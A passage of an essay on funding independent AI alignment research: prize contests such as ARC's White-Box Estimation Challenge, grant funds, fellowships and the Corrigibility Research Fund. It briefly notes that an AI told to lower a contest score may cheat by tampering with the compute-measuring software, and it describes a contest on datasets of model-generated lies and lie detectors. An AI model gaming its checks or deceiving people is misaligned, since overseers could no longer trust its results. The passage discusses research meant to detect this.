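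Elliott Thornley won the most, for two theorems on why shutdown is hard to guarantee and a proposal to train agents that have no preference about when it happens. One judge, Nate Soares, called the entry a great start. Other winners received weaker praise. John Wentworth wrote that an $11,000 proposal wasn't particularly promising in itself but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The organisers had named newcomers as their main audience, so it made sense to reward understanding. That reasoning fits less well with the $6,000 they gave to a team that had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. The team's entry was a full research paper, which a 500-word essay contest can't plausibly have prompted.

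Critics had objected to the judging before anyone won. One pointed out that the four judges had apparently published only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among them. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, thought that large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look fishy to established researchers. The organisers replied that they would have preferred precise criteria, but that nobody had yet defined these problems well enough to write them.

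### Letting a machine keep score

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened in May 2026 with the competition platform AIcrowd, has the precise criteria that the Awards lacked. Contestants receive the weights of a small, untrained neural network and must write a program that estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the inputs are random noise.

The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If the input is a standard normal random number and the neuron turns negative values into zero, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who didn't know the formula could average 10,000 runs of the neuron, with a typical error of about 0.006. In a deep network the formula is no longer exact, because the inputs to later layers are neither normally distributed nor independent, and small errors build up from layer to layer. *Mechanistic estimation for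 wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC has a method that beats sampling on wide networks without running them, but that breaks down as networks get deeper. The goal of the contest is to find a better method.

According to AIcrowd, a program's score on each network is its mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B), where C is the computation it uses and B is the budget, and the lowest average score wins. The organisers rerun final entries on new networks to catch programs that merely fit the test networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for the first phase and $100,000 for the second. A fifth of this is for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, whatever its rank, and smaller awards are for helping other contestants.

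The score did not fully capture what ARC wanted. ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but in the first phase they tended to be variations on it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers responded by making the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give ARC's preferred kind of method a better chance. They had to change the task because a funder who has published a scoring formula cannot quietly favour the more interesting entry, as one who judges by hand can.

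Many of the best contestants also kept their methods to themselves. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the public write-ups, noted that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The leading entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published method, and the contestants who submitted them had explained nothing. Those contestants may have found a powerful technique, or their entries may have partly matched the noise in the organisers' reference answers. ARC can inspect their code, but other contestants can't learn from it.

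The published work contains useful results. One contestant found that multiplying a simple estimate by about 0.992 cut its error to roughly a third, making it as accurate as a much more elaborate method with a five-hundredth of the compute. Two teams also independently built the same set of 66,048 input directions.

The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. One contestant wrote that the organisers would announce the winners on 15 November, but no final results seem to have appeared by early December, so it is too early to say whether the new networks led contestants to develop the methods ARC hoped for.

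### Entries written by AI

ARC encouraged contestants to use AI, partly to find out how much progress it could make on a problem with a clear score. Some contestants had AI do nearly all the work. One wrote in the discussion of jamesrahenry's survey that his AI tools had done most of the work and that he had been "kind of worthless".

Who wrote the code matters little for the score prizes, except that an AI told to lower a number may cheat. ARC warned that contestants could tamper with the software that counts computation, and held them responsible if an AI they used did so. In the second phase, AIcrowd banned all computation outside that software and cut daily submissions from 50 to 10 per team. Automated checks now run on every entry, AI agents may examine flagged entries, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved. AIcrowd didn't attribute these changes to AI-written code, but they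 would make sense if contestants could generate entries with almost no effort.

The prizes for understanding are harder to protect, because someone has to read the explanations. One contestant's appendix was 115 pages long. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) asks contestants to disclose how much of their code and text an AI wrote, and to label any explanation they haven't checked. ARC said it would probably start with the entries that had the highest machine scores, and might skip a submission if it noticed confident but dubious claims. Reading in that order saves the judges time, but they could miss a good idea in a mediocre program.

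AI also changes what a contest buys. ARC's 2022 prize gave it many hours of unpaid human thought, but if an AI does most of the work, a funder can run the AI without a contest. ARC has already done something close to this in a direct collaboration with OpenAI, with no prize involved. ARC had conjectured that some method could always strictly outperform random sampling, and *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Automated researchers at the AI company Anthropic also did better at reducing known alignment failures than 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. A contest still brings in people who may steer the AI in directions its owner wouldn't have thought of. They also pay for their own computing, though the contestant who felt worthless ran out of tokens a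 few times.

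## How do grants and salaries compare with prizes for independent researchers?

For years, independent alignment researchers who needed money usually asked the Long-Term Future Fund. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund is now closing. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other funders have moved into small AI safety grants and that the managers have other work they value more. He also says that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, created legal trouble for the charity that houses the fund, and that over time he limited what he would consider.

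Several newer funders accept individuals. The Transformative AI Fund, which inherits about $0.9 million from its predecessor, takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. According to its announcement, the field mainly lacks organisations, so a researcher who wants to keep working alone is not quite the intended applicant. Lightcone Commons is a platform where evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round, with a new round every three months. One evaluator is Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped run the AI Alignment Prize and describes the platform in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

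*We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of smaller grants, from $5,000 to $50,000, run with the funding platform Manifund. Applicants didn't need a legal entity, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service rather than cash, which helps pay for experiments but not living expenses.

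Fellowships pay better than grants while they last. Anthropic offered its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week for four months, while two people who won a $20,000 grant this year for eight weeks of alignment theory could pay themselves at most $1,250 a week each. But fellows work within somebody else's programme, and researchers who take a job at a research institute give up their independence entirely.

Most grant applicants get nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 grantees from 654 applications across all causes, or 6%. The Alignment Project, a much larger programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute, funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or at most 7.5%.

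UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total available at £27 million, so the average award was at most £450,000. Some reports mistakenly treat the £27 million as the sum awarded to the 60 projects. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for individual grants in the next round. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution, more than four times the Long-Term Future Fund's total payouts.

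Neither funder seems to have published how much of its money goes to people without an institution. The UK programme reported applicants from 466 institutions, and the three projects it highlighted are from a nonprofit and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. An independent researcher may get some of this money by being hired, but probably not by applying alone.

### What grantees produced

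The most useful outside check on small grants is *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a 2021 follow-up by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. He searched online for what the fund's grantees from November 2018 and April 2019 had done in the two or more years since. He left out five grants because of conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out.

| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
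|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very uncertain | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants Sempere felt able to judge, 11 met or beat expectations. That is a respectable record for speculative grants, but another six, which he was too uncertain to judge, accounted for more than a third of the money. A short online search also can't distinguish somebody who produced nothing from somebody who never posted their work. The scale measures success against expectations, so a modest project can score well just by doing what was expected of it. Sempere didn't try to estimate what the grantees would have done without the money.

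There is little later evidence. In 2023 a donor asked the fund how many of the people it had funded to build their skills were doing useful work several years later. Its managers said they had no public data, though informal checks looked good and they were planning evaluations with outside groups. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, did evaluate the fund as a grantmaker, but it says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on that evaluation for the successor, which has a different team. Parikh likewise thinks the fund's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people. If he's right, donors can't conclude much about today's funds from Sempere's figures.

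### Living from grant to grant

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said it often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. One reason given for not using academic pay as the benchmark was that professors also receive prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't provide. Grantees therefore took a pay cut without gaining job security.

They could also lose funding for reasons unrelated to their work. When donations fell at the end of 2022, the fund raised its standards so far that it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

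Slow answers make this worse. The fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was a decent 29 days, but one person who applied in late April 2023 commented that they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. A manager apologised and sent an explanation. The Transformative AI Fund acknowledges that people who wait too long may take a PhD place or a safer job instead. It has hired full-time staff partly to respond faster, but has declined to promise a response time until it can meet one.

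Lightcone Commons runs rounds on a fixed timetable, three months apart, and applications close two months before evaluators make their recommendations. A person who applies just before a deadline waits two months for a recommendation, and one who just misses it waits five. Donors then have up to two months to pay. In the worst case the money takes seven months to arrive, so a researcher living on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one before starting the first.

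Habryka's answer is that donors can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round funds the same project, that money refills the budget. This could close the gap for a researcher who knows one of those people. The first round's recommendations were due around 23 October, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, so it is too early to say how well any of this works.

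### One fund, both methods

The Corrigibility Research Fund began in summer 2026 with money from Peter McCluskey, a longtime donor to alignment work. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper changes to that goal or being shut down. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages the fund as a volunteer. He planned to give away at least $200,000 in 2026, about half in grants and half in retroactive prizes.

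| | Grants | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded by the end of September | $132,000 | $75,000 |
| Recipients | 8 projects | About two dozen researchers |
| Average | $16,500 per project | About $3,100 per researcher |
| Applications | Over 100, seeking about $2.5 million | None required |
| What Harms judged | Proposals and the people behind them | Finished research |

Harms said he relied so heavily on prizes because he can see whether finished work is good and researchers don't have to write applications. He added that a prize draws attention to good ideas and the people who had them, and sometimes buys more research per dollar than a grant. He wanted to use the two methods in sequence, with a grant to start a project and prizes to support it once it had proved its worth.

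The grant recipients included a graduate student, a robotics founder changing careers and a physician who asked for only $1,500. Harms funded about 8% of applicants, close to the rates at the larger programmes. He told applicants that something had probably gone wrong if they spent more than a few hours writing. At three hours each, a hundred applications would have taken 300 hours, which is not much for $132,000 of research. He also gave some early applicants feedback, and several eventual recipients had first sent him proposals that he more or less turned down.

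### Screening out the wrong applicants

Harms considers adverse selection one of his main problems, because an offer of money attracts people who are good at asking for it. He expected many applicants to lie, so he trusts a person's record more than their proposal. He knows this favours people who are already known, so his ideal applicant is an outsider who was interested in corrigibility before the fund existed.

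Harms read every application and rated about three-quarters of them not promising. He then gave 93 of them, one at a time, to the AI model Claude, along with a draft of his criteria. Claude gave the same rating in 73% of cases. Harms pointed out that this isn't impressive, since rating every application "not promising" would have matched his ratings more often. The disagreements were more useful. In about 13% of cases he adopted Claude's rating after a second look, usually by dropping an applicant he had liked. In about 7% he kept his own. He also held video calls with a few finalists he was unsure about.

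Applications that AI had obviously written were a particular problem. Harms could think of innocent explanations, such as poor English or a researcher too busy to write, but others worried him more. The applicant might lack motivation, write worse than the AI, be unable to see how bad its text was, or have told an agent to find money. He counts AI-sounding prose against an applicant, though he admits that this hurts brilliant outsiders and that he sees no way around it.

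It's hard to know how many good people this rule excludes, because nobody follows up with the rejected applicants. Claude didn't help, because it gave credit to applicants whose code did what they claimed, and Harms was worried about a different kind of fraud. He overrode it in two cases where it endorsed established academics whose references to his work he found superficial. He may well have been right, but nobody else checked his judgment.

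Judging finished work avoids some of this, since a researcher can't win by promising something and failing to deliver it. AI-written text is still a problem, as ARC found with its machine-scored contest, and Harms also treats AI-sounding papers as a warning sign.

His preference for people with a prior interest makes fraud unlikely, but it also favors the applicants most likely to have done some of the work without a grant. Two of the eight grantees had contacted him in the spring after hearing him on a podcast, and the robotics founder had already paid for two alignment projects himself. The grants probably bought more of their time, which can still be worth a lot. Another grantee, Florian Dietz, is an independent researcher with a good record who depends on grants like this one, so his grant is more likely to have funded work that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

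Harms cares more about careers than about projects. He would happily spend $25,000 to move somebody from making AI more capable to aligning it, whatever they produced with the money. But he thinks most people don't switch easily, and that those who do often leave alignment later.

### Prizes for work already done

In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes on 30 September, on top of $27,000 he had given in July. Rubi Hudson won $14,000 for a paper on corrigible goals, which Harms considered perhaps the clearest advance in the recent work. Hudson also received a $20,000 grant for a new research group, Principled Agents.

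The grant may well cause new research, but the prize can't have caused the paper, which is dated October 2025, months before the fund existed. Harms also admitted that he had missed the paper when it came out, which shows a weakness of prizes without applications. They save researchers time, but the judge has to find the work. Harms invites suggestions, but this helps only if somebody thinks to send one.

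Harms passed over several of the best-known thinkers on the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Wei Dai. With so little money, he preferred researchers who hadn't already "made it" and who were clearly working on corrigibility now. In 2018 Christiano had defended paying for good work even if the prize hadn't caused it. Harms is also paying for work his prizes didn't cause, but he is choosing people whose next steps are more likely to be changed by the money and attention, which seems the better policy on a small budget.

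Prizes can only influence other researchers who expect more of them to be awarded, so Harms hopes that his will become "regular, predictable, and large". So far they are none of these. He called the awards more ad hoc than he would like, and the fund may not continue after 2026, so researchers can't rely on them for a long project any more than they could on the AI Alignment Prize. The average of $3,100 also wouldn't support such a project for long.

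The next prizes should be a better test because Harms announced in the summer that he would reward work done in 2026, so some winners could have started their research in response. He plans to give more than $60,000 in December. By early December, he doesn't seem to have named the winners or announced the results of his second grant round, which closed on 31 October.

### Paying partly in advance

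A funder can also pay part of the money as a stipend and the rest for results. For a lie-detection contest in 2026, Schmidt Sciences and its partners wanted teams to build datasets of lies that language models had produced themselves. *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition* offered each selected team a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 for computing, then another $15,000 if the dataset met agreed specifications. A team that thought it had an even chance of meeting them could expect $17,500 on average and would get at least $10,000. Selected teams also didn't have to beat each other to earn the $15,000.

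The arrangement works because a funder can check a dataset against a specification. A specification for a new idea about corrigibility would be much harder to write. The funder also still has to choose teams from proposals. The other half of the contest was more conventional. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) invited teams to build lie detectors and test them on models induced to lie in different ways. The research group EleutherAI describes working for four weeks on its entry, against 18 other teams.

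Larger schemes that combine grants and prizes tend to suit institutions. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for a contest on trustworthy software agents offers each selected university team $250,000 and the best team on each side another $250,000. The Laude Institute, which funds computing research more generally, gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman fairly compares this to running science like a startup accelerator, though the losing teams are still paid for their six months.

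Cambridge Digital Minds, a university programme on the possible minds of AI systems, uses a contest to help decide whom to support. Its *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, on how AI systems should treat one another, offers a first prize of $20,000 and then follow-on funding. ARC's prize similarly led to a retreat for its winners.

Lightcone Commons applies a similar idea to grantmakers. It encourages donors to enlarge the budgets of grantmakers whose immediate grants turn out well. This would reward grantmakers for results while still paying researchers in advance. Someone would have to check what the grants achieved, which funders of small alignment grants have rarely done.
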